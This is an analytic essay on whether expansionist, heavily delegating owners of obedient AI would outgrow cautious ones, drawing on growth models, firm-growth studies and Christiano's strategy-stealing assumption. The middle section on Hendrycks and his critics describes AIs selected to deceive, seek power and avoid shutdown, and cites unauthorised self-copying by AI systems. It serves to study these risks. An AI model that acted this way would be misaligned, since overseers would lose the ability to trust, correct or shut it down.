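# Would expansionist and broadly delegating actors outcompete cautious ones if every AI obeyed its owner?

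## The question and the actors in it

Much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. But even if every AI obeyed its owner, the people, firms and states that own these systems would still want different things. Some would hand nearly all their decisions to AI or reinvest all their gains in growth. Others would spend their gains, check their AI's decisions, or wait and think before acting. The question is whether the first group would end up with most of the world's wealth and power, and whether anything could prevent that.

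A *principal* is the person, firm, state or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. AI developers already use the word in roughly this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it to those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests still count. An *intent-aligned* AI is one that tries to do what its principal wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where A is an AI and H is its operator: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property, and contrasted it with an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity.

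The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for H, wrongly believing that H prefers them to oranges, is still aligned. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So a world of obedient AI could still have many accidents, and a principal who lets AI act unchecked would suffer more of them.

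The definition also leaves open who H is. If a million principals each have a faithful AI, the future depends on how much each principal can get done, which depends on what each controls. Friederich (2023) argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that intent-aligned systems would create catastrophic risks of their own, mainly because of power. Perfect obedience is also an idealisation. Anthropic asks Claude to put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness to its principals, and explicitly does not ask for blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Assuming full obedience is useful because it removes one source of trouble and makes the rivalry between principals easier to see.

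### Labour, values and the things valued

When a couple hires a security guard to watch over their children at night, the guard does the labour, the parents' care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parents value, though they may not know the guard exists. In ordinary working life, the worker, the values that direct the work and the people it is meant to benefit are usually closely linked, since most people work, for reasons of their own, largely to benefit themselves and their families. Advanced AI could separate the three.

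This matters because people often worry that humans will not be able to compete with AI. They are probably right about labour. Once machines can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a biological human will rarely be the efficient choice for a job. But people who earn nothing by working could still have AI systems trade, invest and defend property on their behalf, provided they can pay for those systems. An economy with almost no human workers could therefore serve human values well.

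The picture is a little too simple because it treats what a principal wants as already settled, ready for an AI to carry out. Christiano concedes that "what H wants" is even harder to define than "trying", and a principal who gets all advice and news from an AI may come to want different things because of it. Still, the separation isolates our question, which is whether some values would fare worse than others even if AI labour were equally available to everyone.

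### Four principals

Broad delegation, fast growth and a desire to expand can each occur without the others, though talk of "aggressive" actors tends to treat them as one trait. A retired couple might let AI run their entire household, including their finances, without getting any richer. A cautious investment fund might grow for a century while its trustees approve every large purchase. Someone who wants more territory may be bad at acquiring it.

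"Cautious" is just as ambiguous. It can mean *patient*, which is giving the future nearly as much weight as the present and so saving much. It can also mean *reflective*, which is holding off on choices that are hard to reverse until one has thought about what one values. In the discussion beneath Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the commenter riceissa listed six senses in which a preference can be "short" or "long", and separated the weight a person gives the future from the amount of reflection behind a preference. Patience makes an actor richer, because it can invest whatever it does not spend. Reflection may not disadvantage an actor that is only saving, but it can be a great disadvantage where whoever arrives first keeps what they find.

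This report uses four imaginary principals to consider these traits separately. Each starts with 100 of the world's 400 units of resources and has equally capable, intent-aligned AI.

| Principal | Who makes the weighty decisions | Use of income | What the resources are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Delegator | AI, with almost no human review | Spends some, saves some | Ordinary comforts and projects |
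| The Reinvestor | Humans approve large commitments | Reinvests all of it | Its own projects, much later |
| The Pure Expansionist | AI, wherever that is faster | Turns all of it into further expansion | Nothing beyond expansion |
| The Reviewer | Humans, after deliberation | Spends some, saves much | Open until it has thought further |

The Delegator might be a trading firm whose owners read a one-page summary every quarter. The Reinvestor could be an endowment that plans to pay out nothing for a hundred years. It acts as an expansionist because it puts growth before every other present use of its money, but it has a purpose in mind for the proceeds. The Pure Expansionist has no purpose beyond expansion, and might be a movement that measures success in territory and copies of itself. Writers on the subject have nicknamed such actors "locusts", a loaded word, since they would have to be extremely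 intelligent to succeed. The Reviewer might be a city-state that wants to prosper but whose assembly insists on debating any irreversible step. The Reviewer is the interesting test because it is willing to grow, whereas we would already expect an actor that refused to grow at all to lose out.

### What it means to be outcompeted

Suppose that after some decades the Reviewer holds 200 units and the other three hold 3,800 between them. The Reviewer's holdings have doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 25 per cent to 5. Whether it has lost depends on whether the concern was its holdings or its share.

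*The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), distinguishes two possible outcomes of competition between "eudaemonic" agents, who keep their consciousness and their pastimes, and agents who give these up for efficiency. The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their resources and die out, as a species does when a fitter one takes over its habitat. Or they might survive indefinitely in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom calls even this milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use.

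Yet later in the same paper Bostrom allows that efficient rivals could do good on balance while the eudaemonic share shrinks, if they enlarge the total enough. The remarks are consistent, because Bostrom cares about the quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents hold, compared with what they would otherwise have held. If the Reviewer has 200 units because its rivals' inventions made it richer, its falling share does it no harm. If it would have had 1,000 in a world where nobody raced it to the unclaimed land, it is 800 units worse off, even though it never owned those units.

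Share matters in its own right when the prize is fixed or the contest is relative. A bidder for the last free plot of land must have more money than the other bidders, however rich they all are. The same is true in war and, to a fair degree, in politics. A principal can therefore lose political influence while its holdings appear intact. Bostrom describes how powerful agents might take from weaker ones openly, through a coup or a series of small assaults, or quietly, by influencing governments to pass laws that favour the powerful. After enough such laws, the Reviewer would still formally own its 200 units, but others would have written the rules it holds them under.

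The worst outcome is destruction. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers a world in which many parties own a general AI that follows orders and can improve itself. Herd likens it to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round, in which each does best by betraying the others, and expects whoever attacks first to win. Herd grants that there are good arguments that this isn't inevitable. The scenario depends heavily on attack being easier than defence, but it shows that obedience alone offers no protection, since every AI in it obeys its owner.

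Losers sometimes survive by becoming like the winners. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced, and Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose. A forager's grandchildren might flourish as farmers, but the foraging way of life would still be gone. A Reviewer that kept its wealth by giving up review would be in a similar position.

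### What an agreement can cure

Competition can go badly in two quite different ways, and writers often treat them as one.

*Negative-sum competition* leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Suppose the Delegator and the Reviewer each have 100 units and some fear of the other. Each spends 30 on weapons, which cancel out, and has 70 left for everything else. If both had stopped at 5, they would have been equally safe with 95 left each. Neither wants the waste, so both have reason to sign a treaty and pay for inspectors, though trust and verification are serious obstacles.

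A *built-in disadvantage* is harder to remove. An actor has one when its own values forbid or discourage something that a rival will happily do. Suppose the Reinvestor and the Pure Expansionist both reach an untouched star system, and burning the entire system for fuel would get them to the next one slightly sooner. The Reinvestor wants star systems in order to use them some day, so at some point burning them defeats its purpose. The Pure Expansionist has no such purpose, so unlike the Reinvestor, it will burn a system every time doing so brings an advantage.

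Whether the two could strike a bargain depends on what the Pure Expansionist wants. If it cares about how much territory it ends up with, then burning fuel that gains it no extra territory is wasteful by its own standards too, and the two have something to negotiate. If it values growth and consumption for their own sake, a pact to slow down would take away what it wants. Unilateral restraint fails with such an actor for the same reason. Holding back can lead a wary rival to do the same, but a rival that likes racing just gets further ahead.

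Pure expansionism is the clearest source of such a disadvantage, but there are more ordinary ones. An actor may refuse to lie or steal. It may have frail human bodies to protect, or may devote many resources to ensuring that its successors share its values while a rival does not care what its successors want. The Reviewer's habit of stopping to think is another source of disadvantage, even if rivals who never stop are making mistakes by their own standards.

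How much this should worry anyone depends on whether actors with more competitive values would actually arise and grow large. Some conceivable set of values will almost certainly do better than one's own in a given contest, so inventing an opponent who holds those values proves little. If such actors would arise and grow large, the obvious remedy is to stop them from forming or limit their growth, but that requires somebody with enough power over everyone else to be a danger too.

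### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the argument goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which modelled the settlement of space and concluded that selection for speed, more than any settler's wishes, would eventually determine behaviour at the frontier. Bostrom applied the idea to an economy of minds copied into computers. In his early description of broad delegation, these minds hire out one mental function after another, until they are paying "executive-modules" to examine their goals and manage their assets, and those who insist on doing things themselves fall behind. A reply circulating by 2012 was that settlers who want happy lives could expand as fast as anyone and turn to happiness afterwards. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption of 2019, written with humans and unaligned AI in mind, generalised this reply. It holds that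 an actor can gain as much influence as a similar-sized rival by following an equivalent plan, whatever their values. Assadi used the term "evolutionary future" for the feared outcome, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and asked what might prevent it. By 2025, writers on the subject distinguished contests that agreement could end from cases where the strategy-stealing assumption fails.

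Some writers doubt that competition does so much harm to good values. In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that kindness and fairness evolved under fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Millidge said this depends on, among other things, repeated dealings, a memory for reputations and roughly equal power. A steady difference in growth rates would gradually make power less equal.

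## How a gap in growth rates becomes a gap in power

Suppose only the Reinvestor and the Reviewer exist, with 100 units each. The Reinvestor's holdings grow at 30 per cent a year and the Reviewer's at 20. These are continuous rates: growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year, so a full year adds about 35 and 22 per cent. Biologists use the *replicator equation* to work out how shares change in such a case:

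> ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)

Here s is a principal's share, g is its growth rate, and ḡ is the average growth rate of all principals, weighted by share. The equation follows because a share is a principal's holdings divided by the total, and a fraction's growth rate is that of its numerator minus that of its denominator.

At the start the average growth rate is 25 per cent, so the Reinvestor gains 0.5 × (30 − 25), or 2.5 percentage points of share a year. Once the Reinvestor has a 99 per cent share, the average is 29.9 per cent and it gains only about a tenth of a point a year. A fast grower that starts with a 1 per cent share gains equally slowly at first, so it can look harmless for decades.

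| Years | Faster principal's share, from 50% | Faster principal's share, from 1% | Slower principal's holdings, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 73% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 20 | 88% | 6.9% | 55 |
| 30 | 95% | 17% | 403 |
| 46 | 99% | 50% | about 9,900 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 60% | about 22,000 |

After 50 years the Reviewer has less than 1 per cent of the world and is 22,000 times as rich as when it started. Only the difference between the two growth rates affects the shares. Rates of 12 and 2 per cent would give the same shares, but the Reviewer would end up less than three times as rich as when it started. Rates of 3 and 2 per cent would take 500 years to produce the same shares. The growth rates in the example are far outside experience. A report on explosive growth by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes growth of 30 per cent a year as wholly unprecedented.

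The same gap hurts the Reviewer much more when the total cannot grow. If the 200 units were all the land there is, and the shares moved in the same way, the Reviewer would end with 1.3 units instead of 2.2 million. If the two principals lived on separate islands and never traded or fought, their shares would have no effect on either of them. The Reviewer loses power from a falling share only where both compete for the same resources, as when they bid for the last free plot of land.

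The example also assumes that the gap lasts for decades and that the founders' successors keep the habits behind it. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

### Do fast growers keep growing fast?

Firms are the best-studied case. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size, so a large firm and a small one are equally likely to grow by 10 per cent. *Was Robert Gibrat right?* (Guerzoni, Riso and Vivarelli, 2024) reviews the tests. Early studies of large companies, including the 500 largest American corporations, supported Gibrat's law, but later studies that included small firms mostly contradicted it. In 1987 David Evans found, using data on 42,339 American firms, that smaller firms grew faster in 89 of the 100 industries he examined. In 1996 Hart and Oulton found the same among 87,109 British companies, though not among the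 larger ones. Guerzoni and colleagues also followed 1,720 Italian manufacturers founded in 2009 for 11 years. The small ones grew faster at first, but once the less efficient firms had closed, growth among the survivors no longer depended on size.

There is little evidence that being large makes a firm grow faster. If it did, industries would drift towards monopoly. A principal with a lasting advantage in growth would therefore have to get it from something it does rather than from its size.

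Even if a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size, as Gibrat's law holds, some firms could still grow fast year after year. In *Long-Term Firm Growth*, Dosi, Grazzi and colleagues (2019) looked for such firms among about 1,100 American manufacturers with at least 30 consecutive years of data. Each year they sorted the firms into four equal groups by sales growth. Of the firms in the fastest group, 36.6 per cent were in it again the next year and 30.4 per cent were in it three years later, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. About 21 per cent fell to the slowest group within a year. A typical firm also made about 30 per cent of its total sales growth over three decades in its single best year. A few firms, including Intel, grew fast much more consistently, but Dosi and colleagues conclude that high persistence is rare.

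Studies of other countries have found similar results. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, found that Swedish high-growth firms were very unlikely to repeat their high growth and had usually been slowing down in the three years before it. An earlier version of the paper used 432,689 observations from 1997 to 2008. Arata, Miyakawa and Mori (2023), in *The U-shaped Law of High-growth Firms*, used tax records for almost every firm in Japan and found that a high-growth firm's growth typically comes from one large jump. *On the persistence of growth for South African firms* found that a period of strong growth tends to be followed by a weak one.

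This is real evidence against the idea that one firm pulls away year after year, but weaker evidence against selection, because large random swings can hide a small steady advantage. Suppose two principals' growth rates each vary by about 20 percentage points from year to year, and one's average is 5 points higher. That principal would grow faster in only about 57 per cent of single years, which looks close to chance. But the swings partly cancel over time while the advantage adds up, so after 50 years it would have a nearly 90 per cent chance of being ahead.

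The other reason is that a principal doesn't have to stay with one firm. An endowment can sell its shares in a phone maker and buy into whichever firm it expects to make the next successful phone. Its growth depends on how much it saves and how well it chooses investments, and those habits may outlast any product. The American sample also excludes every firm that failed, merged or left the stock exchange within 30 years, so it cannot show how often a bold strategy ruins a firm.

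### Why a gap might close or widen

Dosi and colleagues use the iPhone to explain why fast growth fades. A successful invention raises demand for the inventor's products, but rivals copy it, and eventually most people who want the product have it. To keep growing fast, a firm needs a stream of inventions. Diminishing returns also slow growth, because a principal takes its best opportunities first, so its thousandth factory will probably add less than its tenth. A Reinvestor that outgrew its good opportunities would slow towards the Reviewer's rate.

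Imitation doesn't always close the gap. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Britain's income per head at roughly 5 times Mali's in 1800 and roughly 25 times today, although the technology of the Industrial Revolution was available to copy for most of that period. An average growth gap of only about 0.7 percentage points a year, sustained over two centuries, is enough to produce that change.

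Advanced AI might widen the gap between a leading economy and the rest. At present a rich country can use its output to buy machines, but it cannot quickly buy more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, it could buy labour too, and that labour would produce more output with which to buy still more. AI that does AI research would add another feedback loop, since a better system would help to build its successor sooner. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the leader would grow fastest. Open Philanthropy considered this theory alongside objections to it, including diminishing returns to research and the possibility that a few tasks that are hard to automate would hold back the rest. It judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

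### Could one country outgrow the rest?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, models each economy's output as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant, so the growth rate is always proportional to output.

If a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, a larger country will pull away from a smaller one. A country that starts with 60 units of output and grows at 6 per cent a year would have 150 units after 10 years and 600 after 15. One that starts with 40 units and grows at 4 per cent would have 67 and then 100. The larger country's share of their combined output would rise from 60 to 86 per cent over the 15 years, whereas it would stay at 60 per cent if both grew exponentially at the same rate. The formula gives the larger country infinite output shortly before year 17, so it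 must fail before then. The larger country still pulls far ahead if the acceleration lasts long enough before physical limits end it.

Countries that trade freely grow roughly as one economy, so the competitors are trading blocs, and the largest has the advantage. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world alone, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could pass that threshold through a lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

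Leaving world trade would hurt any country, because none makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on specialised firms in many countries. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output and would pull further ahead. If its economy was doubling every year, it would recover the loss in less than two years. It might not even need to leave, because a credible threat to do so could win it trade terms that preserved its lead.

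Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to a leader outgrowing the rest. A follower can buy a robot and take it apart, train its own AI on the answers of the leader's AI, or learn from an announcement that something is possible. Trade would spread the leader's technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to manufacturers abroad, for example in Germany. The machines built with that advice would then be in Germany, and would build the next generation there. Forethought concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading.

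That conclusion depends on the difference between how much the leader has and its share of the total. Blocking sales abroad raises the leader's share but leaves it poorer than it could have been. A country that only wanted to be rich would sell, and its technology would spread. A leader would give up that wealth for dominance only if it cared about its relative position or feared its rivals. Forethought therefore sees the most likely candidates as an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or a small group that has seized power and uses obedient AI to run the state. Broad delegation would help such a group because it would no longer need the cooperation of officials and business owners who preferred to trade.

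Obedient AI could also make secrets easier to keep. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks will fall sharply once AIs do the research, because no human will hold the sensitive knowledge and no human spy can join the team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and faced no attack or severe embargo. The argument is stronger when every AI obeys its owner, but it covers only secrets that stay inside the laboratory, since a customer could still dismantle a robot to see how it works.

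A lead might also end when technology reaches its limits and the followers catch up. Forethought argues that a country with 90 per cent of world output could make its temporary lead permanent by using it to claim the solar system's resources. These include nearly all of the sun's energy, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth.

A single company would find this much harder. Forethought supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months before rivals catch up, and that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company would have to double its capital every month to get ahead. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after the arrival of AI that can do nearly all human work, though a later note calls faster doubling more plausible if AI has first improved itself rapidly. The analysis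 leaves out military intervention, which a government would surely consider if it saw a company attempting this.

### When what pays keeps changing

A gap in growth rates also takes time to become a gap in power. Assadi observes that many practices that seem bad for competitiveness are widespread today, such as strict limits on nuclear power. One explanation is that technology changes too fast for selection to remove them. A practice that suits one level of technology begins to spread, but before it has displaced the alternatives, a new technology arrives and favors a different practice.

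Under the replicator equation, if the Reinvestor and the Reviewer alternate decades of growing 10 percentage points faster, starting with the Reinvestor, the Reinvestor's share goes from 50 per cent to 73 and back indefinitely. If invention slows down and one way of doing things stays best permanently, the same 10-point lead gives the favoured side more than 99 per cent within 50 years. Assadi warns that the apparent weakness of selection in modern history is therefore a poor guide to a future in which technology has settled.

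Assadi's argument applies better to specific practices than to general habits. Steam engines and battle tactics go out of date, but saving more than one's rivals has been an advantage under many technologies, and so has a readiness to adopt whatever works. The argument also doesn't settle whether rapid change favours the Delegator or the Reviewer. It might favour the Delegator if human review slows its rivals' response to each new invention, or the Reviewer if most inventions harm those who adopt them hastily.

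Habits must also last after a founder dies. Heirs often want something else, which has broken up many fortunes. Assadi suggests that AI could change this, since an AI system need not age, can correct errors in its own records, and may be resettable if its goals drift. But an AI that obeys its current owner will spend the endowment if the heirs tell it to. The Reinvestor's thrift lasts for centuries only if the AI stays bound to the founder's instructions or each generation chooses thrift again.

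### Selection among AIs and among their owners

The best-known argument that selection will shape the AI era is about selection among the AIs themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

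Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions. He expects many developers to build many systems for different purposes. New systems will inherit code, data and designs from old ones, or imitate their behaviour. This resemblance is all that the mathematics of selection requires, so the systems need not reproduce. Useful systems will be copied more than useless ones. Because new versions could appear very quickly, the process might take years or less, compared with millennia in biology.

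Hendrycks then argues that selection among AIs will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. In his account, competition among people drives this selection. A firm checks its AI's work carefully at first, then drops the checks after months without an error. Firms that keep checking fall behind their competitors. Some firms replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and their AIs do better because the looser rule gives them more options. Over many generations, the systems that deceive, seek power and avoid being shut down spread the most.

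Economists and philosophers have objected that the conclusion is too strong. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complains that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments where biologists and economists would use a formal model. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by choosing which animals reproduce. What selection favours depends on who selects, and so far humans decide which AI systems to copy and which to scrap.

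Boudry and Friederich add that market competition can reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who value safety, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs copying themselves and competing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

The dispute has continued. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even careful breeders of AI can fail, because they must judge a complex system by its behaviour and may never see a rare, catastrophic fault. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls on regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving on its own.

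If every AI obeys its owner, much of this dispute no longer applies, because an obedient AI does not deceive its principal or refuse to be shut down. But an AI bred for obedience can still be dangerous. As Boudry and Friederich say, some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army may select its AI for lethality. The part of Hendrycks's story about weaker rules also still applies, because a firm can cheat by telling an obedient AI not to get caught.

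Selection could then act on the owners. They differ in how much they delegate and reinvest, and they may pass on these habits, which may affect their growth. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian selection because they grow without clearly reproducing. That makes biological analogies less reliable, but unequal growth alone is still enough to change the owners' relative shares.

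The reassuring comparison with dog breeding is harder to apply to principals. No breeder has the authority to decide which of the world's states may expand. Customers, investors, courts and regulators act somewhat like breeders for firms, and they can make caution profitable, as they did for airlines. The replicator equation takes growth rates as given, so we can't use it to determine whether the Delegator or the Reviewer would grow faster.

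## Whether cautious actors can copy what aggressive ones do

A gap in growth rates lasts only if the slower principal cannot or will not do what the faster one does. If the Reinvestor pulls ahead by buying robot factories, the Reviewer can buy them too. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is that, more generally, an actor can copy any way of gaining influence that is available to a rival of similar size.

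The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In certain two-player games, both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way of winning such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. They cannot both win, so the second player has no such method. The first player doesn't need to watch the opponent and copy their moves, because the method is available to both.

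### Why equal resources might bring equal influence

The argument about AI starts from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). A unit-sum game divides a fixed prize among n players. Each player chooses an action, and player i then receives a share sᵢ:

> sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ) ≥ 0, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the players' actions, and X is a fact that no player knows, such as which mineral will turn out to be valuable. The game is symmetric if its rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

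Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the prize, whatever X turns out to be, provided it knows how its rivals choose their actions. Suppose the coalition has 99 of 100 players, so that k is 100. Each of the 99 chooses in the same way as the outsider, with the same probabilities if the outsider's choice is random. Since the rules treat everyone alike, each player, including the outsider, then expects 1 per cent of the prize. Against a larger rival group, the coalition would split into teams of the rival's size. These teams need not coordinate with each other, which helps because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

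The theorem offers minorities little protection. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A coalition of more than half the players can pick a number at random and have every member name it, leaving an outsider one chance in a thousand of guessing it. Taylor used a game like this to show that a minority may be unable to secure anything worth having. The Reviewer, with a quarter of the world's resources, would therefore have no guarantee if the other three principals joined forces.

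Even a majority can get less than its proportional share. In one game, five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour divide the prize equally. Two partners who always choose different colours will get at least half of it, so the other three can get at most half, however they play. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the theorem's guarantee cannot be improved, since in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds cannot get more than half.

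Christiano applied the theorem to a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. With an aggressive principal in place of the unaligned AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Influence over the long-run future comes mainly from resources.
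2. Whatever an aggressive principal can do with its resources, a cautious principal with the same amount can do equally well.
3. The influence gained in this way is *flexible*, meaning that its owner can decide later what to do with it.
4. So a unit of resources brings the same influence whoever owns it, and cautious principals keep their share.

The second premise is most plausible for money. An obedient AI can follow a rival's investment plan exactly and put the proceeds in its own principal's account. Other kinds of influence are harder to copy. A principal may gain a lot by working with people who share its values, and a rival whose values are rare cannot do the same. Circumstances matter too, since a principal with no coastline cannot copy the owner of a good harbour. Taylor suggested copying a rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, but admitted that it is not obvious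 how to work this out from what the rival does. The theorem also assumes a prize that nobody can destroy, so it leaves out the destruction that war can cause.

Christiano grants that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and treats it as a plausible default whose exceptions are worth looking for.

### Compete now, decide later

Cautious people could gather flexible influence before deciding how to use it. Money, computers and land are useful for many purposes, so the Reviewer's AI can acquire them while the assembly debates what to do with them. *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, which Christiano published in 2021, describes this plan through two rivals, Alice and Bob, who let their AI systems make money, fight wars and keep them safe while they work out what they want. This would be easier than agreeing to stop competing in the meantime, which would require them to halt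 any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Alice's and Bob's own efforts would soon matter so little compared with the AI's that they would lose nothing by spending all their time thinking.

If this works, the Reviewer can take as long as it likes to choose its ends, but it might still choose badly. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Wei Dai, an AI safety writer, asked whether people think well only under competitive pressure. Dai observed that the intellectual habits of the Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their neighbours' living standards. Dai suggested that without such pressure, habits of thought might drift as clothing fashions do. Dai expected failures of deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that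 10 per cent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, perhaps half of which competition might prevent, and another 10 per cent to harder ones.

These are personal guesses about what cautious people would do with their influence. Even if Dai is right, the Reviewer could keep its full share and waste it.

Slow thinking could also make the Reviewer miss a good bargain. Alice and Bob would both benefit from promising each other fair treatment before either knows who will win. If their AI systems compete at full speed while they talk at human speed, the winner may be obvious before they have agreed on anything. Christiano had imagined humans deliberating for ten years or more, but conceded in the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* that this might not be realistic. Christiano tentatively guessed that the parties would first reach quick agreements to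 protect those who wanted to think slowly.

### Where copying fails even if every AI obeys

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers misaligned AI the most important, but perfect obedience would remove it. Another is that we may live in a simulation, which does not break the assumption in any obvious way. Spending on the present and the drift of values over generations are both large subjects. Most of the other problems would remain even if every AI were obedient.

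An obedient AI has to keep its owner alive, because people want to live and because the AI needs someone to tell it what to do. People are fragile, so a rival that does not care about them could threaten to release an engineered plague without fearing the same threat in return. If every AI obeys its owner, the rival has human owners too, so the advantage goes to whoever has the fewest people to protect, or has specified their goals so completely that their AI can carry on without them. But machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they could turn out to be more vulnerable than people. Christiano thinks that in an extreme case, people could go into cold storage until it was safe to come out. Most would hate this, but he considers it almost certain that nobody will need to.

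Instead of killing the owner, a rival can also change the owner's mind. If an AI pursues whatever Paul wants, anyone who manipulates Paul can redirect all of his resources. Skilled manipulators gain from this, especially those whose own goals are fixed. The Reviewer is an unusually good target because it has kept its goals open and wants to hear arguments. It could refuse to talk to outsiders except under tight controls, but Christiano expects people to find this much harder to accept than physical isolation. Manipulation may therefore be a worse problem than physical fragility.

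Some values may be easier to spread than others. If people accept "maximise the complexity of the universe" more readily than some subtler ideal, then believers in complexity can gain power by preaching in a way that believers in the subtler ideal cannot copy. Christiano ranks this above human fragility because it matters even before AI becomes powerful. He has mixed feelings about the ranking, since changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is no loss, but he would not trust a change of mind if a computer had found the argument by brute-force search.

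Threats favour the side with less to lose. Suppose people who want X hold 99 units, people who want Y hold 1, and the Y side threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The X side would lose 49 units by giving in but might lose all 99 by refusing. It cannot usefully make the same threat, because it would be risking 99 units to gain 1. Christiano has no firm view of how serious this is but can imagine it being "a big deal". Much depends on whether the Y side could carry out its threat, and a rival 99 times its size might be able to stop it from getting the necessary weapons.

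Recklessness gives an advantage to actors who do not mind if the world ends. Suppose a technology makes its users grow faster but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The chance of catastrophe within 50 years is about 40 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the reckless users will have outgrown everyone who refused the technology. Ordinary gambling is less worrying because it ruins only the gambler, so reckless gamblers tend to drop out. With this technology, cautious actors bear the risk even if they get none of the gains.

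Christiano thinks recklessness is not a big deal, because it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Few people want to kill everyone, but Christiano judges that there are still enough of them that accidents are not the larger danger. This is a reason to worry more about deliberate killing, not to worry less about recklessness. Christiano adds that new technology could change the balance between the two risks.

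Simple goals make alliances easier. Two movements that want as much territory as possible can pool their resources and tell one AI to pursue an agreed mixture of their aims. Two Reviewers cannot do this because neither knows its aims yet, so they must agree on who will control what they build together. Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem, because people who want flexible influence have workable ways to cooperate. Ten Reviewers with 10 units each could hold a lottery for all 100. A one-in-ten chance of winning would leave each Reviewer's expected holdings unchanged, and the winner could operate on a larger scale. Or they could divide the proceeds of a joint venture and give every partner a vote on how to use them. Such schemes work best among people who trust each other, and a Reviewer might reasonably prefer staying small to a nine-in-ten chance of ending up with nothing.

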